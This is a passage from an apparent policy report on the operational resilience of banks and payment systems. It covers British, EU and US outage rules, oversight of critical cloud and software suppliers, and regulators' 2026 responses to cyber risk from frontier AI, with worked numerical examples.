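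If markets are under stress on one day in 20, an attack on a random day would do only 2.5% more damage on average than an attack on a calm day. An attacker who waited for a day of stress would do 50% more. Danielsson expects well-resourced attackers to wait, and thinks that a hostile state could even create the stress first, for example by spreading a false report that a bank was failing. The true difference could be much larger than 50%, because the simulation measures missing payments and not the panic they might cause.

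So Danielsson's argument is a reason to prepare, but for bad days rather than average ones. He warns that each attack the authorities absorb makes them more confident that they can handle attacks of that size, until one comes during a crisis. A bank that judged its fallback by the outages of the past three years would make the same mistake.

### What would settle it

To judge whether a firm was wrong to refuse a protective measure, a regulator would need to know how often outages occur, what the measure costs and how much of the loss it prevents. It would also need to know the firm's loss and everyone else's loss separately.

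Suppose a supplier's outage happens once in ten years and costs a bank £10 million. A back-up costing £1 million a year would halve the damage, saving the bank only £0.5 million a year on average, so the bank refuses to buy it. If other people lose £40 million in the outage, the back-up would save society as a whole £2.5 million a year, and the bank is preparing too little. If they lose only £5 million, the saving is £0.75 million a year and the bank is right to refuse. The bank could not tell from its own accounts which case it was in, because they record only its own losses.

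The loss to others is the hardest figure to find. European firms now report how many customers and transactions an incident affects, and large enough financial losses count towards classifying an incident as major. But shops that cannot take cards and pensioners whose money arrives late do not file reports. Researchers could survey shops and households after the next outage, and compare areas that relied on the failed system with areas that did not.

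Regulators could cheaply improve the incident reports by giving all reports of the same event a common label and recording which supplier failed. They could then count shared failures properly and see which suppliers cause most of them. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) studies weaknesses at both the institutions and their suppliers, which is the kind of data a regulator would need to compare the two.

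Exercises could test the theory more directly. If it is right, a bank should be well prepared to lose its own data centre but badly prepared to lose a system it shares with its rivals. A supervisor could time banks' recoveries from both losses, with the usual outside specialists unavailable in the second, and publish the averages without naming banks. If banks recovered equally quickly from both, that would cast serious doubt on the theory. If they recovered much more slowly from the second, the supervisor would still have to rule out that shared failures are simply harder to recover from.

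New rules offer a way to separate the two explanations, because regulators often apply them only to firms above a certain size. Firms just above and just below that size face much the same technical difficulty, but only those above it have to prepare. If the firms above it recover faster in the next shared outage, they could have prepared earlier and chose not to. Whether they should have prepared earlier would still depend on what the preparation cost and what the outage cost everyone else.

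## What do central banks require of banks and payment systems?

Supervisors once treated fraud and computer failures mainly as ways for a bank to lose money. After rogue traders caused huge losses at Daiwa Bank and Barings in the mid-1990s, international banking rules began to treat such "operational" losses as a separate risk against which banks must hold capital. Capital helps a bank stay solvent after a loss, but it doesn't get wages to customers while the bank's systems are down. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024) describes how the 2008 financial crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and the growth of cyberattacks moved regulators towards a second aim of keeping services running or restoring them quickly.

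### One payday under the British rules

Britain's resilience rules for banks and payment system operators took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could meet them. Both groups follow the same steps.

The bank starts by naming its important business services, meaning those whose loss could do intolerable harm to customers or threaten the bank or the financial system. Crediting wages is such a service, but the account database that supports it is not. Defining services by what customers need stops a board from declaring a recovery when the servers are running again but nobody has received any money.

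Next, the bank sets an impact tolerance for the service. It must assume that something has already gone wrong and decide how long customers could wait before the harm became intolerable. Someone whose wages arrive at 6pm instead of 6am may be annoyed, but someone who has to wait until Monday may miss the rent, so the bank decides that wages must arrive by the end of Friday. Its board must approve this limit and review it regularly.

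The bank then maps everything the service depends on, including its data connection to Bacs, the digital certificates that prove its identity, the account records and the cloud provider that stores them, its account at the Bank of England, and the staff who sort out rejected payments.

Finally, the bank tests whether it could stay within its tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. In this invented example, any fault at the bank or its cloud provider strikes at 2am on Friday, and the bank needs three hours to credit a million accounts once its systems work again:

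| Fault | Time to recover | Wages arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The main data centre loses power | 4 hours to switch to the second site | 9am Friday |
| An intruder has corrupted the account records | 15 hours to find and load a clean copy | 8pm Friday |
| The cloud provider fails | 30 hours to rebuild the service elsewhere | 11am Saturday |
| Bacs fails on Wednesday night and sends no instructions | Outside the bank's control | Unknown |

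The bank would miss its tolerance if the cloud provider failed, so it has to address that weakness. It could keep a stripped-down copy of the account records with another provider. If that copy took 12 hours to start, the wages would arrive at 5pm on Friday.

Without the rule, the bank would have compared the price of the extra copy with its own expected loss, and might have refused. The rule instead requires a limit based partly on harm to customers, which makes the bank prepare for more than its own losses. But the bank chooses the limit and writes the scenarios, so a supervisor has to check that the limit is strict enough and the scenarios are severe enough.

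Fines alone would influence banks much less than a supervisor who reads their test results and insists on repairs before anything fails. In December 2022, regulators fined TSB £48.65 million for failures in managing its 2018 IT migration. If a bank has a 1% chance each year of such a fine, the expected cost is under £0.5 million a year. That would hardly persuade a board that was unwilling to spend £4 million a year on a fallback.

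### A tolerance for the whole system

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. It has a system-wide end-of-day tolerance for critical payments, and it expects the largest firms to take that into account when they set their own tolerances. These are the banks that supervisors consider systemically important, the biggest insurers and the financial market infrastructures. They must consider whether a disruption at their firm would spread to other firms or stop people and businesses from trading.

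A smaller bank has no such duty and can set its tolerances by considering only its own customers and safety. This is a weakness if small banks fail together. In a simulation of American payments, Eisenbach and colleagues found that groups of small banks could impair one of the largest banks on many days of the year. The Bank of England recognises that a disruption common to many small firms could be systemic.

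The committee's tolerance is also limited because supervisors can take action against a bank or a payment operator, but not against the financial system as a whole. If Bacs goes down for two days and every bank can show that its own systems were ready, payments miss the committee's tolerance even though no bank has breached its own.

Britain has some ways of finding such gaps in advance. The Bank of England's cyber stress tests put several banks and operators through the same scenario. Under a programme called CBEST, testers imitate real attackers to probe individual firms. The authorities and the industry also rehearse a disruption every two years, and in 2022 they spent two days simulating the paralysis of a globally important bank. Between exercises, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group brings firms and authorities together to find shared risks and agree on solutions.

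As in the two-bank example, such a group can help firms that would invest if they trusted each other to do the same. It can't fine anyone, so it depends on regulators' rules when firms would rather leave the cost to others.

### Two hours to restart

Payment system operators have less time than banks to recover from a disruption. The Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, which central banks and securities regulators agreed in 2012, require operators to plan to restart critical computer systems within two hours and complete settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme circumstances.

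The two-hour limit makes sense for a payment hub. If the £344 billion that CHAPS settles each day were spread evenly over 12 hours, a two-hour stoppage would hold up about £57 billion and a ten-hour stoppage about £287 billion. T2's outage in February 2025 lasted about ten hours, five times the limit.

The two-hour limit suits a fire or a power failure, after which the operator can switch to a second site that holds the same data. If an attack damages the data, the second site may have copied the damage. Kashyap and Wetherilt point out that an attack can also have a hidden phase. Experts believe the NotPetya software sat on its victims' machines for several weeks in 2017 before anyone noticed. If an intruder began altering payment records 15 working days ago, every nightly back-up since then contains the alterations, so the operator has to restore the last clean copy and reprocess 15 days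 of transactions.

An operator that restarts within two hours in these circumstances may send money to the wrong accounts. Payments in an RTGS system are final once settled, so the operator cannot simply cancel a mistaken one. Banks would then pass on money that did not belong to them, spreading the error with each payment.

Under international guidance on cyber resilience from 2016, an operator must still be able to restart within two hours, but it should use its judgment about whether to do so if restarting could make things worse for itself or others. After the 2022 stress test, the Bank of England's committee made a similar exception to its end-of-day tolerance.

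The exception is sensible, but an operator with a slow recovery plan can now claim that it is being cautious, and an outsider will find it hard to tell the difference. In T2's 2025 outage, for example, technicians waited to switch sites because they suspected a database fault. Waiting would have been right for that fault, but the fault was in the hardware, so the delay wasted hours. To reduce this problem, a supervisor could ask operators to show in rehearsals that they can restart in two hours when the data are sound, and to settle beforehand how they would check the data and who would decide whether to restart.

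Supervisors can also order operators to make changes after a failure. When Visa Europe's systems partly failed in June 2018, the Bank of England used its legal powers to make the company carry out every recommendation of an independent review. Rules for banks cannot bind a payment hub directly in this way.

### Europe's law

The EU put its requirements into a single law, DORA, which has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies. A bank's board is responsible for technology risk and cannot pass that responsibility to a supplier. The bank must identify its critical functions, set a recovery time for each, keep back-ups, and test its continuity plans at least once a year, including a switch to its reserve systems. When it restores data after an incident, it must check that they are correct. The most important firms must also undergo a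 simulated attack, normally every three years.

DORA addresses the secrecy that Kashyap and Wetherilt describe. A bank must send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it, so it cannot hide a serious break-in from its supervisor to protect its reputation. But sharing information with rivals remains voluntary, so another bank may still not learn of a weakness in time to fix it.

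DORA does less about the risk of many banks depending on the same supplier. Before a bank signs a contract for an important service, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies heavily on that supplier. Both questions are about the bank's own dependence. If ten banks each gave one modest contract to the same cloud provider, and each could replace it in six months, every bank could reasonably accept the risk, but one failure would still hit all ten at once. The EU has separate powers over the suppliers themselves, and regulators could use those powers to look at all ten contracts together.

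### America's guidance

American regulators rely more on guidance and inspection. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they published recommendations for keeping the main financial markets working through a regional disaster. They recommended that clearing and settlement organisations aim to recover within two hours, and that firms with a large role in critical markets aim to recover within four.

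The 2003 paper was unusual in starting from a shared failure. It recommended that a firm's back-up site should not depend on the same power, water, transport, telecoms or workforce as the main one. This separation is harder to achieve with software. Two data centres 500 miles apart are safe from the same flood, but an attacker who finds a flaw in software they both run can stop them together.

In 2016 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators proposed a stricter, binding two-hour recovery time for the systems on which the rest of the financial sector most depends, but they never adopted it. In a 2020 paper on operational resilience for the largest banks, they brought together existing rules and good practice and asked banks to set a "tolerance for disruption" much like the British one. A separate rule requires banks to tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within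 36 hours. Payment and clearing operators that the government has designated as systemically important do face a binding two-hour recovery standard.

Guidance gives banks more freedom to find cheap solutions, and American examiners can still press a bank on weaknesses they find. But voluntary guidance works poorly against shared failures, because no bank in the ten-bank example would buy a fallback on its own.

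### The six principles

Kashyap and Wetherilt proposed six principles for regulating cyber risk in 2019, before the British rules and DORA existed. The first three are for supervisors of individual firms, and the others are for authorities responsible for the whole system. Set beside the rules that followed, they show where the rules correct firms' incentives and where they do not:

| Principle | Main rules that apply it | What the rules correct | What remains |
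|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assume an attack will succeed | Impact tolerances, DORA recovery plans | Neglect of rare events | A firm can still call a shared failure implausible |
| 2. Plan for long, system-wide disruption and scarce specialists | British scenario tests, joint exercises | Plans that suit only one firm's failure | Seven of ten banks may still wait for the same specialists |
| 3. Discuss recovery times with firms | Supervisors' reviews of tolerances and plans | Firms' poor knowledge of the harm to others | Knowing about the harm does not make prevention profitable |
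| 4. Stress test common weaknesses | British cyber stress tests | Shared exposure that no firm can see alone | Customers and investors see no results for individual banks |
| 5. Set recovery expectations for the system | End-of-day tolerance, two-hour rule | Limits based only on a firm's own losses | No single firm answers for the system's tolerance |
| 6. Encourage different choices of software and infrastructure | Few | Very little | The price of popular software still leaves out the shared risk |

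The rules follow the first principle almost completely. British rules require a firm to start by assuming that its defences have failed. The second principle is harder to enforce, because a bank can write a convincing plan that depends on specialists whom nine other banks also expect to call. Supervisors could detect this overlap by adding up the specialist hours assumed in all ten plans and comparing the total with the hours the available specialists could work.

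For the sixth principle, Kashyap and Wetherilt suggested using stress tests in place of a tax on popular software. A test could assume that the most widely used program has failed but its competitors still work. Suppose seven of ten banks run program X and three run program Y. If the test assumes X has failed, the three pass easily, but each of the seven has to show that it could manage without X. If that costs a bank £4 million a year, a bank choosing new software will add £4 million a year to the cost of X.

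Kashyap and Wetherilt call this approach blunt. If too many banks moved to Y, the next test would have to assume that Y had failed. Banks might also choose an obscure program that few people have checked for flaws. A supervisor would do better to reward banks for having a workable replacement than for running a different program from other banks, because seven banks that can switch to Y in a day are safer than ten banks running ten badly maintained programs.

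### Must a bank plan for the loss of the payment system?

The rules make a bank think about losing a payment system, but they do not make it provide another one.

In Britain, Financial Conduct Authority guidance says that firms should test scenarios such as the loss of critical outside services and disruption at other market participants, so a bank that never considered the failure of Bacs would struggle to defend its tests. However, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, accepts in its guidance that a firm may be unable to stay within its tolerance if essential infrastructure, such as power, transport or telecommunications, is unavailable. A bank can make much the same argument about Bacs, since it cannot run Bacs itself.

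In the EU, a bank's duties depend on who runs the payment system. DORA treats a private company that operates payment infrastructure as a technology supplier, so a bank has to manage its dependence on that company and have a plan for leaving it. Central banks that operate payment systems are not treated as suppliers. A euro area bank therefore has a clearer duty under DORA to plan for trouble at a private card processor than at T2, which the ECB operates and which has no equivalent competitor. The ECB planned to partly address this gap with its live trial of the emergency channel in March 2026.

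It makes more sense for the operator to build one good back-up, and for banks to prove that they can connect to it, than for each bank to build its own. Ten separate replacements for Bacs would waste a great deal of money and would be useless unless they could exchange payments with each other. The weakness of this arrangement is that a bank can finish its work on paper, by recording that it depends on Bacs and that Bacs has a recovery plan, without learning what it would do if that plan failed.

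Supervisors could reasonably start by requiring preparations that are worthwhile even if only one bank makes them. For example, if Bacs sent no instructions for Friday's wages, a bank could advance each of its million customers the same amount as last month and correct mistakes later. If the average wage is £2,000, the bank would lend £2 billion until the real payments arrived. If 3% of the customers had changed jobs or stopped work, it would have to recover up to £60 million from 30,000 people. The plan needs careful legal and financial preparation, but no agreement from other banks. Customers could spend the money as long as cards or cash machines were working.

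A bank can't make outgoing payments on its own, because another bank has to receive them. If the employer's bank and the employees' banks agreed on a common format for emergency files, they could exchange wage instructions directly and settle the totals later. No bank gains much by adopting the format first, so a regulator would have to require it, as with the fallback in the ten-bank example.

### The response to frontier AI in 2026

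The heads of the largest American banks met the Treasury and the Federal Reserve in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, before any authority had changed its rules. Such a meeting could convince each bank that the others were taking the threat seriously, but it could not make any of them pay for protection that mainly benefits others.

In May the FCA, the Bank of England and the British Treasury said in a joint statement that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the risk, spend accordingly on replacing outdated systems, and consider whether they had suitable insurance. They also said firms should be able to fix more flaws, and fix them faster, including those in suppliers' products and free software, and should consider using AI to defend themselves.

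The joint statement introduces no new expectations, according to a footnote. The authorities evidently thought the existing rules already covered the threat, which is a fair judgment for a bank's own systems. A firm that has assumed a successful attack and tested its recovery does not need a new rule just because the attacker now uses AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that in September the Financial Conduct Authority said frontier AI was "exposing existing cyber- and operational resilience weaknesses". This also suggests that the regulator saw poor compliance as the problem. But the existing rules were weakest on shared failures, and the joint statement did not strengthen them.

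European authorities were more worried about the system as a whole. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). In its formal *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), adopted on 25 June and published on 7 July, the board concluded that defensive efforts by single firms would be insufficient, and that there was not yet a fully effective way to reduce the risk if many institutions were attacked at once. It wanted AI developers, software makers, security companies, volunteers who maintain free software, banks and authorities to coordinate their response. In June, Adrian and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund made a similar argument, calling for a "whole-of-nation approach".

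In its warning, the ESRB also draws attention to the cost of defence for small institutions. Much of that cost is fixed. For example, a security team that costs €2 million a year would take 0.2% of the income of a bank that earns €1 billion, but 4% for one that earns €50 million. The ESRB fears that the least prepared institution could affect the stability of the whole system. It therefore wants authorities to consider cooperation between institutions and to make sure that operators protect payment and settlement systems. The warning is general and does not order any particular firm to act.

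On the day the warning appeared, the ECB wrote to the banks it supervises directly. Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reported that the letter went to 110 banks. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's supervisory board, gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines. In the short term, she wanted banks to repair flaws faster, improve their monitoring and check their suppliers. In the longer term, they should replace outdated technology and improve their recovery plans. She also told them to address without delay the weaknesses supervisors had already found, including in the 2024 stress test.

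The deadline and the follow-up make the letter stronger than the British statement, although Buch also based it on existing DORA requirements. A supervisory team reviews each bank's plan and monitors its progress, so a board that submits a weak plan will have to explain it. The letter suggests exercises in which many systems fail at once or a cloud service goes down, but does not require them. None of the suggested exercises involves the loss of a payment system.

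The ECB also promised to compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. Each bank writes its plan without seeing the others, so only the ECB can tell whether the 110 plans would work at the same time. Many plans may rely on the same few security companies, or on the same AI developer for automated defences. The ESRB has warned that depending on a small number of AI providers is a concentration risk. If the ECB's comparison covers only common weaknesses inside banks, it will miss these dependencies.

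Supervision takes time from some of the experts who have to repair the flaws. AFME, which represents large banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, asked the ECB to delay DORA's simulated attacks and cancel the annual questionnaire on technology risk. The ECB kept the questionnaire but moved its deadline from September 2026 to February 2027, and said it would consider changes to inspections case by case. Postponing a questionnaire frees up staff with little loss. Delaying the simulated attacks is harder to justify because they show which repairs matter most, though a bank in the middle of emergency repairs may learn little from one.

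AFME also said that banks may need more downtime to install repairs. A bank that stops payments for two hours on a Sunday night may spare its customers a much longer outage. But after a flaw appears in a widely used program, many banks will want to stop on the same night, and customers with accounts at several of them would be unable to pay from any. Supervisors who allow more downtime could ask banks in the same market to take turns when the flaw is not too urgent.

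Cyber agencies in Singapore, Canada and Australia published guidance on frontier AI, and the ECB referred its banks to it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the main economies, urged firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. The board can recommend this preparation but cannot fine banks that ignore the recommendation.

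Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's annual review of banks, published in November, found deficiencies in cybersecurity and technology at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The first figure is a poor guide to how serious the weaknesses are, since supervisors who look hard will find something almost anywhere. The scores are more troubling. The theory predicts that banks will look after their own systems and neglect the shared ones, but many of these banks had trouble with their own systems too.

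In December the ECB was still reviewing banks' action plans, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). Its supervisors can order a bank to replace an old server or hire more staff, but they have much less power over a cloud company or software maker that dozens of those plans depend on.

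## Who answers for the suppliers that banks share?

A bank's main leverage over a cloud company or software maker is its contract. Contracts work fairly well when a fault hurts one customer, but much less well when the same fault stops hundreds of customers on the same day.

### What a contract leaves out

Standard cloud terms usually cap the provider's liability to a customer at roughly the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and they exclude lost profits. Many software contracts have similar caps. After the CrowdStrike outage, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited CrowdStrike's liability to single-digit millions.

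Suppose the ten banks from the earlier example all use one cloud provider and each pays it £10 million a year. An outage costs each bank £50 million and society £5 billion in all. Under the cap, the provider owes the ten banks at most £100 million, or 2% of the damage. Removing the cap would let the banks recover their £500 million, but the shops and households that bear the other £4.5 billion have no contract with the provider.

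The provider has a fair reason to refuse more liability. If the chance of an outage is 1% a year, accepting liability for the full £5 billion would cost it an average of £50 million a year, half of what the ten banks pay it. It would also need £5 billion available when an outage happened, because all ten banks would claim at once.

Few banks can insist anyway, because each is one customer among many and moving its systems elsewhere takes a long time. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported that the EU had drafted a decision to bring Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure under its competition law for dominant digital platforms. That could eventually make switching easier, but it would not change who pays for an outage.

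Customers of online software can often see little of a provider's security controls or the other companies it relies on, according to Liber (2026), in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain*. A bank might therefore buy its payroll software, fraud checks and customer chat from three companies and believe it has spread its risk, when all three run on the same cloud.

DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, which helps authorities see which suppliers firms share. The ESRB warns that the registers may miss dependencies further down the chain, including open source components, and that some institutions do not have to keep one. British firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

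### How a supplier becomes "critical"

The EU and Britain now oversee some suppliers directly. Both call them critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could disrupt the whole financial system.

In the EU, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, choose the suppliers together. They consider how important a supplier is to the system, whether it supports essential financial activities and whether its customers have alternatives. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that they named 19 suppliers in November 2025. The list includes cloud providers, telecoms companies and consulting companies, according to A-Team Insight.

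In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties, generally on the regulators' recommendation. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes the procedure. The supplier can make formal representations, and the Treasury then has three months to reach a final decision. It also tells the supplier which of its services are "material", because more detailed rules apply to those. The regime took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury made the first four designations only on 13 July 2026. It designated five more suppliers on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

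| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| Number so far | 19 | 9 |
| Suppliers | Include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Equinix, Bloomberg and LSEG Data & Risk | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
| Anthropic or OpenAI | No | No |
| Strongest sanctions | Daily fines on the supplier; orders to banks to stop using it | Public censure; limits or a ban on serving financial firms |

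The November round brought the British regime closer to payments, because Bottomline and Form3 provide technology that banks use to send and receive them. The government expects the number of suppliers covered to stay small, which leaves out medium-sized suppliers whose failure would still cause harm. A-Team Insight noted that companies missing from the EU's list had caused some of the disruptive incidents. The American provider in Kotidis and Schreft's study would probably never qualify, because its clients sent such a small share of Fedwire payments.

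### What the overseers can do

Designated suppliers in Britain must test themselves against disruption scenarios, report incidents in stages and assess their own compliance, according to Thomas, in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Regulators can also commission reviews by outside experts. Suppliers must also communicate openly with regulators and customers during a major incident, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

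These powers let an overseer check what no bank can check alone. Suppose a cloud provider tells each of ten banks that it can move the bank's systems to another region in four hours. The provider may be able to do this for any one bank but not for all ten at once, because the other region lacks the capacity. Each bank can test only its own move, but an overseer can ask the provider to demonstrate all ten together.

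The overseers have much less power to make a supplier act on what they find. Under DORA they issue recommendations, which a supplier may decline if it explains why. They cannot fine a supplier for declining, but they can fine one that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on its remedies. The fine is up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover per day, for at most six months. For a supplier with sales of €100 billion a year, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total.

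If a supplier refuses, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of it. British regulators cannot fine a designated supplier, but they can restrict or ban its services to financial firms. Neither threat is very believable against the largest cloud providers. Ordering hundreds of banks to leave AWS would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent, as both AWS and the regulators know. The threat is more serious for a supplier that banks can easily replace, but such a supplier is less likely to be designated.

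A narrower order would be easier to carry out. Regulators could stop banks from adding new services to a platform until the supplier fixed a known weakness. Existing payments would keep running, but the supplier would lose sales, which would probably put more pressure on it than a reprimand.

Enforcement is even harder when a supplier's parent company is abroad. The British list names local companies such as Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, but their parent companies are American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have. European and British authorities agreed in January to cooperate on overseeing these suppliers, so a supplier on both lists may at least face similar demands.

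Designation does not change the contracts or make a supplier liable for the losses of shops and households. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* repeats that financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). A flat fee would cover the cost, but a fee that rose with the number of banks relying on a service would also work as a crude version of the tax on shared exposure that Kashyap and Wetherilt could not see how to design. Suppliers would pass the fee on to banks, making the most widely used service slightly more expensive than its rivals. If fees covered only the cost of oversight,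 they would probably be too small to change many decisions.

### AI developers as suppliers

Neither list includes a company that specialises in developing AI models. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, EU officials said such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, said some had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable, according to Business Quarter. Overseers may already have partial oversight of some models, because Google and Amazon sell access to them through their cloud businesses. In Britain that would depend on which services the Treasury has listed.

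Third parties supplied 53% of the most important AI systems at British financial firms in 2026, up from 35% in 2024, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts.

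One reason not to hurry is that firms in the same survey rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly important, and third-party systems in that group make up less than 4% of all their AI systems. Most banks could probably lose an AI supplier today and still make payments. But 40% of respondents already see their dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

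In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Jonathan Shelby (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that most AI rules require models to be accurate, fair and well documented, while resilience rules require services to survive the loss of something they depend on. A model can therefore meet the first set of rules even if the service that relies on it would fail without it. Resilience rules already cover AI in principle, but firms often give AI to model-risk teams that do not share records with the people who plan for outages.

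Shelby proposes that a firm first list every AI component behind each important service, including AI hidden inside purchased software. The firm then assesses how badly the service would suffer without each component and what could replace it. A component is "substitutable" if another supplier's model could take over, "degradable" if staff or simple fixed rules could keep a reduced service going, and "irreducible" if neither is possible.

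If a bank replaces its old rules for monitoring transactions with an AI model and then deletes the rules, the model is both critical and irreducible, which puts it in Shelby's highest tier of risk. If the bank keeps the old rules up to date, the model is degradable and the risk is much lower. Similarly, a bank that names human staff as its fallback and then cuts those staff no longer has a working fallback.

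AI models can also fail without stopping. Suppose a bank handles 2 million payments a day and its fraud model wrongly blocks 2,000 of them. After the supplier updates the model, it wrongly blocks 40,000. The service has been available all day, so the bank has not breached an impact tolerance measured in hours of downtime. Shelby therefore wants tolerances for correctness as well as downtime. This is sensible, but hard to apply to a model that the bank reaches over the internet and that the supplier can change without notice.

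Finally, the firm adds up everything that depends on the same AI supplier, since several minor uses can amount to a major exposure. This total shows only that firm's exposure, not the sector's. If six of ten banks use one developer and four use another, all six may record the second developer as their substitute. If the first developer's service stops, the second suddenly has to serve ten banks instead of four. Shelby accepts that firms cannot assess this risk themselves and that authorities would have to.

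Anthropic suspended access to its latest models this year, citing American export controls, and all its customers lost them at the same time. According to the ESRB, all but one of the leading AI providers used by the EU's financial sector have their headquarters outside the EU. A European bank with a second American developer in reserve would be protected if the first had a technical fault, but perhaps not if American law changed. Losing access would be worst for a bank that used the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems, because attackers with a stolen or open-weight model could keep using theirs.

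### Software that nobody owns

Regulators can write to a cloud provider, but much of the software the financial system relies on is open source, which means anyone may use and change the code. Often only a few volunteers maintain it, and there is no supplier to designate or contract to enforce.

Aldasoro and colleagues point out that finding and disclosing a flaw can be worth much more to the whole system than to the firm that does it, especially when many institutions share the same code. Suppose a thorough search of one code library costs £1 million and would save each of 50 banks £100,000. The banks would save £5 million in total, but a bank that paid for the search alone would lose £900,000. If all 50 shared the cost, each would pay £20,000 and gain £80,000, though any one bank would gain £100,000 if the other 49 paid for the search without it. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore recommend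 that institutions coordinate their searches and share information.

This problem affects repairs less than searches. A bank that fixes a library only for itself must reapply the fix to each new version, so it saves itself work by giving the fix to the maintainers.

AI has made software flaws easier to find, so the shortage is now of people to check and repair them. Suppose a project receives 50 reports of possible flaws a week and each takes three hours to check. That is 150 hours of work, enough for about four full-time staff, and the project may have none. According to the ESRB, one of the main constraints on defenders is that some open source projects cannot repair flaws as fast as others find them. Most "bug bounty" programmes, through which companies pay outsiders who report flaws, are reducing their payouts because of the new models, according to Aldasoro and colleagues.

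Some of the new money in 2026 came from AI developers. When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic pledged $4 million to open source security organisations and up to $100 million in credits for using the model. OpenAI's model found the PHP flaws. This help is useful, but it is voluntary and mostly pays for finding flaws, not for the time volunteers need to deal with the results. Governments can also pay, as Germany has done since 2022 through a public fund for maintaining open source software.

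The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products that contain software, puts duties on the companies that profit from the code. Makers must build products securely and normally repair flaws for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Most other duties begin in December 2027, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

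The act also addresses free-riding by requiring a maker that finds a flaw in an open source component of its product to tell the maintainers and share any fix it writes. Volunteers who do not sell their software have no duties under the act. Foundations and other organisations that support open source projects used commercially by others have light duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and cannot be fined.

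This places the burden on companies that can afford it, but it does not require them to search the components for unreported flaws or to pay the maintainers. The act also does not make a bank share its repairs when it builds an internal system from free libraries, because the bank is not selling a product. Financial supervisors could close that gap by asking banks to report and share the flaws they find in open source code, which would cost little beyond staff time.

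### Would different suppliers help?

If shared suppliers are the problem, the obvious remedy is for banks to use different ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* that risk managers and regulators see concentration among technology suppliers as a barrier to resilience. Whether diversification helps payments depends on who diversifies.

In the earlier example of ten equal-sized banks whose customers pay one another at random, suppose each cloud provider has a 1% chance a year of failing on a busy day. If all ten banks use one provider, there is a 1% chance a year that no payments go through on a busy day. If five banks use one provider and five use another, and the two fail independently, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance that exactly one provider fails is nearly 2%. When one fails, only a quarter of payments go through, because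 both the payer's bank and the recipient's bank must be working.

The expected loss therefore rises from 1% of a day's payments to about 1.5%. Splitting the banks is still worthwhile if a total stoppage does far more harm than a partial one. It may do so, because people with accounts at two banks could still buy food in a partial stoppage. But splitting is a poor way to protect wages, which have to move between banks.

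A better arrangement is for each bank, or the operator they all use, to run on both providers at once, so that payments stop only if both fail. On paper, that would cut the 1% risk to 0.01%. It also means paying for two sets of systems, training staff on both and keeping the records on each identical. The software that divides the work between them can also fail. If it has a 0.5% chance a year of stopping everything, the total risk is about 0.51%, and half the gain is lost. If the chance is 1%, adding the second provider does not reduce the risk. The T2 outage, in which a component failed together with the mechanism meant to replace it, is a reason not to trust the 0.01% figure.

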